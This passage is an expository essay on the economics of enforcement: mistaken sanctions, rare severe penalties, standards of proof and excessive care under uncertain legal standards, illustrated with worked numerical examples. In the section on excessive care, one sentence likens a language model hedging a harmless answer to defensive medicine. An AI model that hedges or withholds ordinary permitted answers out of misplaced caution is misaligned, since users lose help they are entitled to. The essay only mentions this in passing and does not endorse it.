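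A lower sanction is the right response only if the authority can't reduce its checks, or can't do so without losing something else. Polinsky and Shavell describe a common example, which they call general enforcement. The same roadside police officer may notice both littering and drivers running red lights, so cutting patrols to save money on littering would also let more drivers run red lights. There must be enough patrols for the more serious offence, so the checking rate for littering is effectively fixed, and the littering fine can be well below the maximum. If patrols also mistake harmless behaviour for littering, and the standard of evidence can't change, the two-group formula supports lowering that fine further.

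### Rare severe penalties and risk

In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence: Why Not Hang a Price Fixer Now and Then?* (1980), Block and Sidak examined the same trade-off in competition law, where the extreme version would be to catch very few price fixers and ruin those few. They considered four common objections and rejected three.

One objection to harsher penalties is that they would encourage victims to bring more lawsuits, which would raise the cost of enforcement. Block and Sidak answer that this happens only if the penalty is paid to the victims, which isn't necessary. Another objection is that if every offence carries the same extreme punishment, offenders have no reason to choose a less serious one. Block and Sidak reply that this doesn't matter if the threat deters price fixing of every degree. They also reject the objection that rare, severe penalties expose people to too much risk.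 They think this risk doesn't deter socially useful acts, and that it makes such penalties better at deterring price fixers than frequent, mild ones.

Block and Sidak accept one objection to draconian penalties for price fixing, which is that courts make mistakes. Companies selling a standard product may submit identical sealed bids without colluding, and some agreements between competitors make them more efficient. A court may mistake either for price fixing, so the risk of punishment also falls on companies whose conduct is useful. Block and Sidak conclude that until prosecutors and judges stop making such mistakes, threatening price fixers with these penalties isn't the best use of enforcement resources. Polinsky and Shavell, whose earlier work on risk Block and Sidak built on, describe the article as an argument for lower sanctions on risk-averse people.

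Mistakes alone would not justify a lower sanction, as the two-group example showed, because risk-neutral firms care only about the average loss. Risk aversion changes this result. In the pollution example, the owner of a small firm that always trucks its waste has $100,000. His satisfaction rises with the logarithm of his wealth, a standard way to represent moderate risk aversion. He faces a 2.5% chance of a wrongful $5,714 fine. The average loss is $143, but he would pay up to $147 to avoid the risk. The table compares this arrangement with two others in which the fine is ten times as large.

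| Share of firms inspected | Fine | Average wrongful fine per clean firm | What the owner would pay to avoid the risk | Part that nobody receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5,714 | $143 | $147 | $4 |
| 2.5% | $57,143 | $143 | $212 | $69 |
| 1.74% | $57,143 | $99 | $147 | $48 |

In the second row, the authority cuts inspections in proportion to the increase in the fine, as it would for risk-neutral owners. The average wrongful fine stays at $143, but the owner now treats the risk as a $212 loss. An owner who earns $180 from operating would stay open in the first row and close in the second. Rare, severe fines drive out more benign activity here, but also deter discharges more strongly.

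In the third row, the authority uses that extra deterrence to cut inspections further. A similar owner who discharges now faces the same deterrent as in the first row, and the clean owner's loss is back to $147, so no more clean firms close than before. But the treasury collects only $99 of that $147 on average, and the other $48 is pure loss, compared with $4 in the first row. If nearly all firms are clean, the rare, severe fine is worthwhile only if an inspection costs more than about $188, the point at which the saving on inspections covers the added burden of risk.

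Risk aversion therefore gives the authority a reason to stop raising the fine, even with deterrence held constant. Polinsky and Shavell think risk aversion can justify a substantial reduction, given how many law-abiding people bear the risk. Png's subsidy compensates the owner for the average loss of $143 but leaves him with the same small chance of a ruinous fine.

### When harm to the falsely accused grows faster than the penalty

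A false accusation can do damage out of proportion to the formal penalty. A small wrongful charge may be a nuisance, but a large one may make somebody lose their home. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) work out the consequences for institutions that score applicants and audit some of them. Strategic classification is the study of how to score people who can change the information the scorer sees. For example, a lender may want to use applicants' reports of their own assets, which are very informative about honest borrowers but easy to fake.

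In the model, applicants compare the cost of faking, including the risk of an audit, with the cost of qualifying honestly. In one example, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant and getting caught is worth −1, a difference of 2. Earning a credential costs 0.6, and faking an asset report costs 0.2 before counting the risk of an audit. If audits catch 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If they catch 40%, it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. As in Becker's argument, only the product of the detection rate and the penalty matters to applicants.

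In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's lending model, audits also flag honest applicants by mistake, at a fixed fraction of the rate at which they catch fakers. Suppose half of applicants are qualified, the fraction is 0.22, faking costs 0.4 and a flagged applicant ends up 6 worse off than an accepted one. An audit rate of 10% is just enough to stop all faking, and the lender decides 98.9% of cases correctly. At 50%, there are no more fakers to deter, and wrongful flags reduce accuracy to 94.5%. Above about 76%, qualified applicants expect to lose more from wrongful flags than acceptance is worth, so they stop applying and the lender gets only half of its decisions right. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that accuracy peaks at the rate that just stops faking, provided that the benefit of stopping it justifies auditing at all.

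In that version, all qualified applicants leave at once because they are identical. In a simulation of 200,000 applicants, their alternatives to applying and costs of faking vary. Under the simulation's settings, some qualified applicants start to leave once the audit rate passes 7.6%, but the last fakers stop only at 15.8%, when about 12% of qualified applicants have left. Even the lowest audit rate that deters every faker can therefore discourage some honest applications.

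To find the best mix of audits and penalties, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti hold deterrence constant, so heavier penalties come with fewer audits. As in Becker's result, a lender that ignores the suffering of wrongly flagged applicants then prefers the heaviest penalty it can impose, because fewer audits cost less and lead it to reject fewer good applicants by mistake. A planner who cares about the falsely accused must weigh how many there are against how much each one suffers. If the penalty doubles and audits halve, half as many honest applicants are wrongly flagged. Total harm stays the same if each suffers twice as much, as with risk-neutral people, but it doubles if harm rises with the square of the penalty, because each then suffers four times as much.

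The best penalty in that last case is

Δ = √[2(*qα* + *c*) / (*κqα*)]

Here Δ is how much worse off a flagged applicant is than an accepted one, *q* is the qualified share of applicants, and *α* is the ratio of wrongful flags to correct ones. *c* is the cost of audits, and *κ* is the weight the planner gives to the harm of false accusations. The formula applies if the result is between the lowest penalty that can deter faking and the legal maximum. A larger *κ* lowers the best penalty, and a higher audit cost raises it.

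The formula doesn't include the profit from faking, so if faking becomes more profitable, the planner should audit more often and leave the penalty alone. By Becker's argument, the planner should instead raise the fine if offenders are risk-neutral and can still pay a larger one.

Another of their simulations shows how far the lender and the planner can disagree. It sets *q* = 0.5, *α* = 0.16, *c* = 0.12 and *κ* = 0.22, with a maximum penalty of 8, and stopping the most tempted faker requires an expected penalty of 0.85. The formula gives the planner a best penalty of about 4.8 and an audit rate of about 18%, while the lender would choose the maximum penalty and audit about 11%. The lender's choice wrongly flags fewer qualified applicants, about 1.7% compared with 2.9%, but does about two thirds more total harm to the falsely accused because each suffers nearly three times as much.

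But neither choice leads any qualified applicant to withdraw. In the model, applicants consider only the average penalty, which is the same in both cases, and only the planner accounts for the faster-growing harm. The result therefore supports lighter penalties for the sake of people who are wrongly flagged. If honest applicants considered the full harm in their decisions, the result would also show that lighter penalties discourage fewer of them from applying.

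Another simulation covers 12,000 applicants with varied features and budgets, and lets the lender choose its scoring rule and audit rate together. Each wrongful flag does a fixed amount of harm. The penalty for a caught faker varies between applicants, but the lender can't set it. The lender does best at an audit rate of about 0.80, while social welfare is highest at about 0.75. The lender therefore audits more than the planner would, whereas it audited less when it could choose the penalty. With penalties fixed, the lender can't substitute harsher penalties for audits, and the planner can spare honest applicants only by auditing less, unless it changes the scoring rule.

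## Heavier sanctions with stronger proof

In the two-group example, only a low sanction could protect benign acts, because the standard of proof was fixed. The authority sanctioned half of the harmful acts it examined and 6.25% of the benign ones, whatever the size of the sanction. Most authorities can also decide how strong the evidence has to be. Kaplow adds this choice and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that mistaken sanctions can be a reason to make sanctions heavier, as long as the authority also demands stronger proof.

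### How the evidence threshold works

In Kaplow's model of monitoring, the authority first announces how much it will spend on checks, how large the sanction will be and how strong the evidence must be. Firms then decide whether to act, and the authority examines a share *π* of all acts. Kaplow represents the evidence from each examination by a single number *x*, such as a blood-alcohol reading. The authority imposes the sanction if *x* is above the evidence threshold *xT*.

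Harmful acts tend to produce stronger evidence than benign ones, but some benign acts produce stronger evidence than some harmful ones. *GH*(*xT*) is the share of harmful acts whose evidence falls short of the threshold, and *GB*(*xT*) is the share of benign acts whose evidence does. The authority therefore sanctions an examined harmful act with probability *pH* = 1 − *GH*(*xT*) and an examined benign act with probability *pB* = 1 − *GB*(*xT*). It would like *pH* to be high and *pB* to be zero, but lowering the threshold raises both. The pairs of values for all possible thresholds form a curve.

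The slope of this curve, *P′*, is how many percentage points *pB* rises when a lower threshold raises *pH* by one point. It depends only on cases right at the threshold, since a small change in the threshold affects no others. If benign acts produce evidence of exactly that strength half as often as harmful acts do, the slope is 0.5.

Kaplow uses a simple curve, *pB* = *pH*ᵅ, where a larger *α* means more accurate evidence. With *α* = 4, the curve passes through the pair in the two-group example, because 0.5⁴ is 0.0625. If the authority raises the threshold until it sanctions only a quarter of the harmful acts it examines, it sanctions 0.4% of the benign ones.

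Social welfare is

*W* = ∫ (*b* − *h*) *fH*(*b*) d*b* + *γ* ∫ *b* *fB*(*b*) d*b* − *e*

The integral over harmful acts adds up the benefit *b* of each act minus its harm *h*. It starts at *bH* = *π* *pH* *s*, the expected sanction for a harmful act, because firms that would gain less are deterred. The integral over benign acts adds up benefits alone, starting at *bB* = *π* *pB* *s*. The functions *fH* and *fB* give the number of firms at each level of benefit, *γ* is the number of benign firms per potential offender, and *e* is spending on enforcement.

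At the best threshold,

*fH*(*bH*) (*h* − *bH*) = *γ* *P′* *fB*(*bB*) *bB*

The left side is what society gains from slightly weaker proof. *fH*(*bH*) measures how many potential offenders are close enough to the margin to change their minds, and *h* − *bH* is the harm each would have done minus the benefit each gives up. The right side is what society loses from deterring legitimate acts. There are *γ* benign firms for each potential offender, their risk of being sanctioned rises at the rate *P′*, *fB*(*bB*) measures how many of them are near the margin, and each of those gives up an act worth *bB*. The authority should accept weaker evidence if the left side is larger and demand stronger evidence if the right side is larger.

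In the two-group example, the harm is 80 and the authority examines 80% of acts. With 100 benign firms per potential offender and a sanction of 200, the condition becomes

80 − 160*pH* = 100 × 4*pH*³ × 160*pH*⁴

The solution is a *pH* of about 33%, which makes *pB* about 1.2%. The authority should therefore raise the threshold even if it keeps the sanction the same.

### Raising the sanction and the threshold together

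The authority can do better still by raising both the sanction and the threshold. Suppose it doubles the sanction from 200 to 400 and raises the threshold until *pH* falls from 50% to 25%. The expected sanction for a harmful act is still 80, so it deters the same potential offenders. The expected sanction for a benign act falls from 10 to 1.25. The table compares the loss per potential offender under this policy and the alternatives when there are 100 benign firms for each potential offender.

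| Policy | Sanction | *pH* | *pB* | Expected sanction, harmful act | Expected sanction, benign act | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50% | 6.25% | 80 | 10 | 50 |
| Lower sanction only | 78 | 50% | 6.25% | 31 | 3.9 | 19.5 |
| Stronger proof only | 200 | 33% | 1.2% | 53 | 1.9 | 5.5 |
| Heavier sanction and stronger proof | 400 | 25% | 0.4% | 80 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

Requiring stronger proof protects benign acts with much less loss of deterrence than lowering the sanction to give the same protection, since a lower sanction weakens deterrence in the same proportion as it protects benign acts.

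In *Burden of Proof*, Kaplow (2012) attributes the difference to which cases each change affects. A heavier sanction affects every case above the threshold, including those with overwhelming evidence. A lower threshold adds only cases that were previously too weak, and a larger share of those are mistakes. At the starting point in the table, lowering the threshold adds half a point to *pB* for every point it adds to *pH*. A heavier sanction raises both expected sanctions by the same percentage, which is equivalent to adding an eighth of a point to *pB* for every point added to *pH*. For the same gain in deterrence, lowering the threshold therefore chills legitimate acts four times as much as raising the sanction.

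More checks have the same advantage as a heavier sanction but cost money. If the authority examines every act instead of 80%, and raises the threshold until *pH* is 40%, a sanction of 200 still gives an expected sanction of 80 for a harmful act, while the expected sanction for a benign act falls from 10 to about 5. Kaplow concludes that an authority should combine many checks with strict proof where checks are cheap, and fewer checks with looser proof where they are expensive.

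Kaplow shows that the earlier advice to keep the littering fine well below the maximum no longer follows if patrols can mistake harmless behaviour for littering and courts can adjust the standard of proof. It is then better to raise the fine to the maximum and convict only on very strong evidence.

Kaplow's trade lowers the average loss of innocent firms, unlike Becker's trade of fewer checks for heavier sanctions. In the example, each sanction doubles, but the share of benign acts that lead to a sanction falls from 5% to 0.3%, about a sixteenth of what it was. Even if a wrongly sanctioned firm's suffering rises with the square of the sanction, as in Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's example, the average suffering falls to about a quarter of its earlier level.

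Kaplow argues that mistakes alone are a poor reason to keep sanctions small, though he does not claim that the largest possible sanction is best in practice. Combining heavier sanctions with stronger proof also requires offenders who can pay. If no firm in the example could afford more than 200, the authority could only use stronger proof, and the loss would be 5.5 instead of 0.8.

### Innocent people whose evidence looks guilty

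All of this depends on stronger proof clearing the innocent faster than the guilty, which doesn't always happen. In Block and Sidak's example of identical bids, the court has only the bids as evidence. However close a match it requires, honest and rigged bids meet that requirement equally often.

Kaplow's definitions show what happens in such a case, although the following derivation isn't his. Suppose a share *k* of benign acts produce evidence exactly like that of harmful acts, and the rest never produce enough to reach the threshold. Then *pB* = *k* *pH* at every threshold. The expected sanction for a benign act is

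*π* *pB* *s* = *k* × (*π* *pH* *s*)

The term in brackets is the expected sanction for a harmful act, which the authority holds constant. The expected sanction for a benign act therefore stays constant too, no matter how heavy the sanction or how strict the standard of proof. If *k* is 1/8 and the expected sanction for a harmful act is 80, the expected sanction for a benign act is 10.

The best policy in this case is instead to lower the threshold of proof and check less often. Stronger proof protects nobody here, so the authority can save money this way without discouraging any more benign acts. To protect benign acts, it must give up deterrence, pay a subsidy or find a different kind of evidence, such as records of meetings between the bidders.

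Even a few such cases limit what the trade can achieve. Suppose 1% of benign acts look exactly like harmful ones, and the other 99% follow the curve *pB* = *pH*⁴. Doubling the sanction and halving *pH* then lowers the expected sanction for a benign act from 10.7 to about 2, but raising the sanction further cannot bring it below 0.8, which is 1% of 80. The outcome is worse than this average suggests if firms know in advance that their own acts will look harmful, because each of those firms expects to lose the full 80 and most will hold back.

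Before relying on heavier sanctions and stronger proof, an authority needs to know how strong the evidence is against the innocent people it examines. The overall false positive rate doesn't measure this, because a rate of 6.25% might come from weak evidence that a stricter standard would reject or from strong but misleading evidence.

### Investigations and audits

In Kaplow's model of investigation, a culprit faces scrutiny with probability *πH*. For someone who does something benign, such as driving a van through a neighbourhood on the night of a burglary, the probability is *πB* times the share of potential offenders who commit the harmful act.

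Becker's trade of less enforcement for heavier sanctions can fail when innocent people may be sanctioned by mistake. Suppose the police halve their effort on each case, and the culprit's chance of scrutiny falls from 40% to 20%. An innocent person's chance might fall only from 1% to 0.7% if hurried detectives are more likely to pick the wrong suspect. Doubling the sanction would restore deterrence but raise the expected sanction for the innocent by 40%.

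Trading a heavier sanction for stronger proof isn't guaranteed to work either. Under monitoring, Kaplow can rule out failure when the authority starts from the best policy. If weaker proof chilled no more than extra checks, the authority could save money by replacing checks with weaker proof, so its policy wouldn't be the best one. Under investigation, extra effort may itself catch culprits more selectively, which gives the authority another reason to pay for it. The argument then no longer shows that stronger proof clears the innocent faster than the guilty. If stronger proof doesn't do this, raising the sanction and the proof threshold together can increase chilling.

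But this requires an unusual curve. With *pB* = *pH*⁴, the trade works as well under investigation as under monitoring, because the number of crimes and each innocent person's risk of scrutiny stay the same. More generally, chilling cannot rise if the evidence a court treats as stronger is always more typical of guilt. Investigation is therefore a serious problem for Becker's argument, but it matters for Kaplow's mainly when courts judge evidence badly.

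When an authority enforces the law by investigating harmful acts, deterring more of them reduces both investigation costs and the number of innocent suspects. Kaplow finds that the authority may therefore want to deter even some harmful acts whose benefit exceeds their harm, though deterring such acts is never best in his monitoring model.

Audits create a different difficulty because their total cost rises with the number of acts. A food inspectorate has to pay for more visits when more restaurants open, whereas a police patrol costs about the same however many cars pass. In the example, doubling the sanction and halving *pH* brings back benign acts worth between 1.25 and 10, or about 5.6 on average. If the authority audits 80% of acts and each audit costs more than about 7, auditing these acts costs more than they are worth. The trade still reduces chilling, but society would be better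 off without the extra acts.

### Why stronger proof can produce more false positives

Raising the threshold of proof makes each benign act that is examined less likely to be sanctioned. But it also encourages more people to engage in benign acts, so more people risk a wrongful sanction. Kaplow shows that the total number of wrongful sanctions can rise as a result.

Suppose 1,000 firms could each perform one benign act, with benefits spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the sanction is 2,000. If 4% of benign acts lead to a sanction, the expected loss from acting is 80, so only 200 firms act and 8 of them are sanctioned. If stronger proof lowers the risk to 2%, the expected loss falls to 40, so 600 firms act and 12 are sanctioned. Wrongful sanctions rise by half, but 400 more useful acts take place.

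If benefits are spread evenly, this happens only when people forgo more than half of benign acts. When most people still carry out their benign acts, stronger proof reduces false positives under monitoring.

When enforcement relies on investigation, the number can also rise because weaker deterrence leads to more crimes and hence more suspects. Suppose a court deters 96% of potential offenders if it convicts 60% of the culprits it tries, but only 80% if it convicts 50%. Moving to the stricter standard raises the share of potential offenders who commit the crime from 4% to 20%, so there are five times as many investigations. On the curve *pB* = *pH*⁴, an innocent defendant's chance of conviction falls from about 13% to 6.25%, but each innocent person's risk of being tried and wrongly convicted still grows to about 2.4 times what it was. Kaplow thinks this is most plausible when the threshold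 is already fairly high, though on this curve it happens only when the threshold is low.

### The best threshold and "more likely than not"

American civil courts generally hold a defendant liable if the evidence makes it more likely than not that the claim is true. This standard, known as the preponderance of the evidence, may seem a natural place to put the threshold. In Kaplow's model, it corresponds to the condition

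1 − *FH*(*bH*) = *γ* *P′* [1 − *FB*(*bB*)]

Here 1 − *FH*(*bH*) is the share of potential offenders who act, and 1 − *FB*(*bB*) the share of benign firms that act. The condition holds when cases at the threshold are as likely to be harmful as benign. It shares only *γ* and *P′* with the condition for the best threshold. The harm *h* doesn't appear, so the rule would require the same probability of guilt for a trivial offence as for a disastrous one. The rule also doesn't depend on how many people are close to changing their minds about whether to act.

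The two thresholds can be far apart. In the example, with a sanction of 200 and 100 benign firms per potential offender, a firm whose evidence just meets the best threshold is only about 3% likely to have done harm. Requiring a 50% likelihood would lower *pH* from 33% to about 13%. The share of potential offenders who act would rise from just under half to four fifths, and the loss would rise from 5.5 to about 18.

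If the harm were only 5 and there were one benign firm per potential offender, the best threshold would instead require a probability of guilt above 99.9%. Kaplow proves that the required probability can take any value, depending on the circumstances.

Most people would call it unjust to fine a firm that is 97% likely to be innocent. Kaplow's measure of welfare gives no weight to this objection, because it counts a false positive as harmful only if it discourages a useful act. Anyone who thinks punishing the innocent is wrong in itself will want a higher threshold than his condition gives, or will at least consider the condition incomplete.

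But Kaplow has a good reason for refusing to judge a legal system by the share of defendants who are guilty. He imagines police who put parking tickets on cars at random and a court that upholds half of them by tossing a coin. Paying the meter doesn't change a driver's risk of a fine, so nobody pays. Every ticket the court upholds is then correct, although the system deters nobody. A system that deters nearly all harmful acts could look terrible by the same measure, just as most failed breath tests are wrong when hardly any drivers are drunk.

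When an instrument supplies the evidence, an authority can apply the best threshold directly by setting the speed or blood-alcohol reading that leads to a fine. Most trials combine many kinds of evidence, and for these Kaplow suggests that courts could ask how many times more likely the evidence would be if the defendant were guilty than if innocent. The right ratio would vary with the offence, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how juries would respond to such an instruction.

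### Costly punishment

Prison, unlike a fine, is costly to society as a whole. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2011) argue in *Better that ten guilty persons escape* that this cost alone can explain why criminal courts demand such strong proof, without assuming that convicting the innocent is morally worse than acquitting the guilty.

As in Polinsky and Shavell's model, people choose only whether to commit a crime, with no useful activity to give up, and the police are equally likely to bring innocent and guilty people to court.

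If punishment were free, the best threshold in this setting would be the one that deters most. Kaplow derives the same result for a similar model in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*. Deterrence depends on the gap *pH* − *pB*, which is largest where *P′* = 1. This threshold also minimizes the sum of the two error rates, in line with Png's finding that the errors count equally. On the curve *pB* = *pH*⁴, the court would there convict 63% of the guilty and 16% of the innocent people it tried.

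Rizzolli and Saraceno point out that the court should require slightly stronger proof than this if punishment is costly. Suppose it tries 100,000 people, and a slightly higher threshold lowers everyone's chance of conviction by one percentage point, whether they are guilty or innocent. The gap between the guilty's and the innocent's chances of conviction stays almost the same, so the crime rate hardly changes, but the court sends 1,000 fewer people to prison. If each prison term costs the prisoner and the state a total of $75,000, society saves $75 million.

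As the threshold rises, each further reduction in wrongful convictions means giving up more correct ones. On the same curve, once the court convicts only half of the guilty people it tries, lowering the rate of wrongful conviction by another point lowers the rate of correct conviction by two points. The best threshold balances the additional crime against the money and suffering saved. Rizzolli and Saraceno find that it is far above the level that minimizes errors when the expense and suffering of punishment are large compared with the harm of the crime, and close to that level when the crime is very harmful.

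This fits the looser standard for many administrative fines but fits criminal law less well. Courts don't accept weaker evidence for murder than for theft, although longer prison terms for murder also raise the cost of punishment.

Kaplow finds that costly punishment can raise or lower the best threshold. Stronger proof makes a sanction less likely for any given act, but it also leads more people to act, some of whom are sanctioned. In the two-group example with no benign acts at risk, raising the threshold until *pH* falls from 50% to 40% increases the share of potential offenders who act from 20% to 36%. The share who are sanctioned rises from 8% to about 11.5%, so costly sanctions would be a reason for weaker proof. With 100 benign firms per potential offender, most sanctions fall on benign firms. Raising the threshold until *pH* falls from 33% to 30% then reduces the total number of sanctions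 by more than a quarter, so costly sanctions would be a reason for stronger proof.

Rizzolli and Saraceno start from the threshold at which deterrence is greatest, where a small change has almost no effect on crime. Kaplow's model starts from the best threshold, where the authority has already given up some deterrence to protect benign acts or to avoid deterring too much, so a small change does affect how many people act.

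Rizzolli and Saraceno's result is convincing for random checks that put few useful activities at risk. It is weaker as an explanation of proof beyond reasonable doubt, because police usually investigate serious crimes instead of checking people at random. Requiring stronger proof leads to more crimes, and investigating them brings more innocent people under suspicion. Those people probably do not give up much useful activity, but those wrongly convicted still suffer the harm of prison.

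### When more accurate evidence makes decisions worse

In Kaplow's monitoring model, better evidence is always valuable if the cost of obtaining it is set aside. With *pH* at 50%, raising *α* from 4 to 5 lowers *pB* from 6.25% to about 3.1%, which reduces chilling and leaves deterrence unchanged. Kuvalekar, Ramos and Schneider (2022), in *The Wrong Kind of Information*, describe a situation in which better evidence can reduce welfare, even when lawmakers adjust the maximum penalty to suit the evidence.

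In their model, a person deciding whether to undertake a risky project has two pieces of information about it, only one of which a court can later verify. For example, a doctor deciding whether to operate may have a laboratory result, which goes into the file, and an impression from examining the patient, which nobody can check afterwards. An unbiased doctor wants to operate only if the operation will probably succeed, while a biased doctor gains from every operation. The court can impose a penalty if the operation fails, and it tries to punish only biased doctors.

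The difficult case is a negative laboratory result. The law should then encourage an unbiased doctor to operate if the examination is favourable enough to outweigh that result, but stop a biased doctor from operating if the examination is also negative. The table assumes that 9 out of 13 projects are good and that the unverifiable information is right 75% of the time. Both values come from Kuvalekar and colleagues' illustration. Penalties are multiples of the benefit from a successful operation.

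| | Laboratory test right 70% of the time | Laboratory test right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, test negative but examination positive | 74% | 63% |
| Chance of success, both negative | 24% | 16% |
| Smallest penalty that stops a biased doctor when both are negative | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| Largest penalty at which an unbiased doctor still operates when only the test is negative | 1.89 | 0.69 |

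A penalty of 1.5 can deter the biased doctor without discouraging the unbiased one when the test is less accurate, but no penalty can do both when the test is more accurate. A negative result from the more accurate test makes failure more likely, so both doctors have more reason to fear punishment. The unbiased doctor also cares about the failure itself, so he becomes reluctant faster than the biased one. Lawmakers then have to choose between letting biased doctors operate against all the evidence and discouraging unbiased doctors from using what they learned from the examination.

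With these numbers, the change happens when the test is right 75% of the time. If 55% of doctors are unbiased and the court convicts whenever it thinks a doctor is more likely biased than not, average welfare drops at that point from about 0.51 to 0.47, on a scale where a successful operation counts as 1 and a failed one as −1. Welfare returns to about 0.51 when the test is right 80% of the time. Kuvalekar and colleagues stress that their result is local. A large enough improvement in the verifiable information always raises welfare, because a nearly perfect test leaves little for the examination to add.

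Improving the doctor's own judgement never reduces welfare in their model. With better judgement, an unbiased doctor has more confidence to go against the test after a favourable examination, and a biased doctor has more reason to expect failure and a penalty after an unfavourable one.

Their conclusion differs from Kaplow's because, in his model, the evidence appears after the act and only the authority uses it, so greater accuracy simply helps to separate harmful acts from benign ones. In Kuvalekar and colleagues' model, the doctor sees the laboratory result before deciding and knows that the court will see it too. A more accurate test therefore makes it riskier for the doctor to act on good reasons that the court can't verify.

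## Excessive care under an uncertain standard

Someone who fears a mistaken penalty may keep doing the activity but take excessive care, like a driver who refuses a lawful glass of wine. In defensive medicine, for example, doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. A language model that hedges a harmless answer may be doing something similar.

### How much care a fine produces

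Suppose a factory cleans its wastewater before releasing it. Each unit of care costs $1,000, and the law requires 10 units, which is also the best level for society. An inspector later estimates from a sample how much care the factory took, and fines it if the estimate is below 10. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. If σ is 1, about two thirds of estimates fall within one unit of the factory's actual care.

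A factory that takes *x* units of care expects to pay, in thousands of dollars,

*x* + *F* · Φ((10 − *x*)/σ)

Here *F* is the fine and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the Φ term is the probability of a fine. A factory that takes exactly 10 units obeys the law but still pays the fine half the time.

One more unit of care costs 1 and lowers the expected fine by (*F*/σ) · φ((*x* − 10)/σ), where φ is the height of the bell curve. The factory keeps adding care until this saving has fallen to 1, which gives

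*x* = 10 + σ√(2 ln[*F*/(σ√(2π))])

It follows this formula only if the total cost is lower than the cost of taking no care. The table is a worked example with invented figures, in thousands of dollars.

| Fine | σ | Care chosen | Chance of a fine | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 12.0 | 2.1% | 12.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 12.7 | 0.3% | 13.0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 13.5 | 0.03% | 13.7 |
| 20 | 3 | 14.2 | 8.1% | 15.8 |
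| 20 | 5 | 14.8 | 16.7% | 18.2 |
| 20 | 7 | 0 | 92% | 18.5 |

In the first three rows, the fine rises fiftyfold but care rises by only 1.5 units, because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution that a small safety margin removes nearly all the risk. The slow rise depends on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. If they followed a logistic distribution with the same standard deviation, large errors would be more common, and a fine of 1,000 would lead to 14.1 units of care.

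Less accurate inspections have a larger effect. The factory needs a wider margin to be safe, but each unit of care removes less of the risk. At σ = 5, it spends almost 50% more than the law requires and still has a one in six chance of a fine.

Meanwhile, taking no care becomes more attractive, because large errors also let careless factories pass. A factory that takes no care escapes the fine 2.3% of the time at σ = 5 and 7.7% of the time at σ = 7. When σ rises just above 6, taking no care becomes cheaper than being careful, and the factory drops from 14.5 units of care to none, although the fine and the legal standard haven't changed.

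### When people do too much and when too little

The illustration uses a flat fine, but courts usually make a careless defendant pay for the harm. Calfee and Craswell (1985) analyse this case in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*. In their model, the court measures care correctly, but nobody knows in advance what it will count as "reasonable". They note that in 1974 Peter Diamond had studied courts that mismeasure care, and that extra care changes the chance of liability in the same way in both models.

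Let *H*(*x*) be the expected harm that remains when a person takes *x* units of care, and *q*(*x*) the probability that a court would find that care inadequate. Someone who must pay for all the harm if found at fault minimises *x* + *q*(*x*)*H*(*x*). At the best level of care, *x*\*, one more unit would cost exactly as much as the harm it prevents. Calfee and Craswell's condition for over-compliance, rewritten here in terms of care, is

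−*q*′(*x*\*) *H*(*x*\*) > −[1 − *q*(*x*\*)] *H*′(*x*\*)

The left side is the private reward for extra care, which is the fall in the probability of liability times everything the person would have to pay if found liable. The right side is the part of the prevented harm that the person ignores because a court might not have made them pay for it. If the right side is larger, the person takes too little care.

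*Deterrence and Damages* (Craswell 1999) illustrates both outcomes with a firm that has a 1% risk of leaking toxic waste. A leak would do $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the firm changed its operations, so the change prevents $10,000 of expected harm. If the firm has a leak without having made the change, it has a 25% chance of being held liable. The table varies the chance of liability for a firm that has made the change.

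| Chance of liability after the alteration | Expected damages the alteration saves | Multiple of harm that makes the saving $10,000 | Flat fine that does the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $2,500 | 4 | none |
| 20% | $5,000 | 2 | $20 million |
| 10% | $10,000 | 1 | $6.7 million |
| 5% | $12,500 | 0.8 | $5 million |

If the alteration doesn't affect the chance of liability, Bentham's *h/p* rule correctly sets damages at four times the harm. In the 10% row, ordinary damages are already correct, and quadrupling them would save the firm $40,000 for preventing $10,000 of harm. Bentham's rule would still work there if courts recalculated the multiple for each defendant, but a firm that made the alteration would then pay $50 million for a leak, compared with $24 million for a firm that didn't.

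Over-compliance is therefore most likely where better behaviour sharply reduces the risk of punishment. Craswell expects this to be common. A driver's speed doesn't affect whether a police officer is present, but an officer is more likely to stop a driver going thirty miles per hour over the limit than one going five over. Prosecutors also concentrate on serious offences, and victims with small losses often don't sue.

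Greater total harm also strengthens the incentive to take excessive care, even if extra care can't prevent most of that harm. If both leaks in the 20% row did $2 million more damage, the alteration would still prevent $10,000 of expected harm, but it would save the firm $6,000 in expected damages instead of $5,000. Each percentage point cut from the chance of liability is worth more when the firm has more to lose. Risk aversion strengthens the incentive for a similar reason.

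Calfee and Craswell also show that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If courts set the standard too high as often as too low, and all accidents do the same damage, people take too much care unless the best level of risk is close to zero. If the errors are normally distributed, the dividing line is a standard deviation of about four fifths of the best level of risk. When the best risk is 1%, people lean towards too much care if the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points and too little if it is 1 point.

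Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, prove more generally that if the standard firms expect is right on average, they take too much care when uncertainty is small enough and too little when it is large enough. Their proof assumes that a firm's costs fall steadily to a single lowest point and then rise, so care changes gradually as uncertainty grows.

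The factory's care drops suddenly because its costs have two low points. Conditions that consider only small changes around the best level of care can miss this. At σ = 7, the factory does better by taking no care than by over-complying, but the flat-fine version of Calfee and Craswell's condition predicts over-compliance because a factory taking 10 units would save $1,140 in expected fines by spending another $1,000 on care.

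### Liability for the harm that care would have prevented

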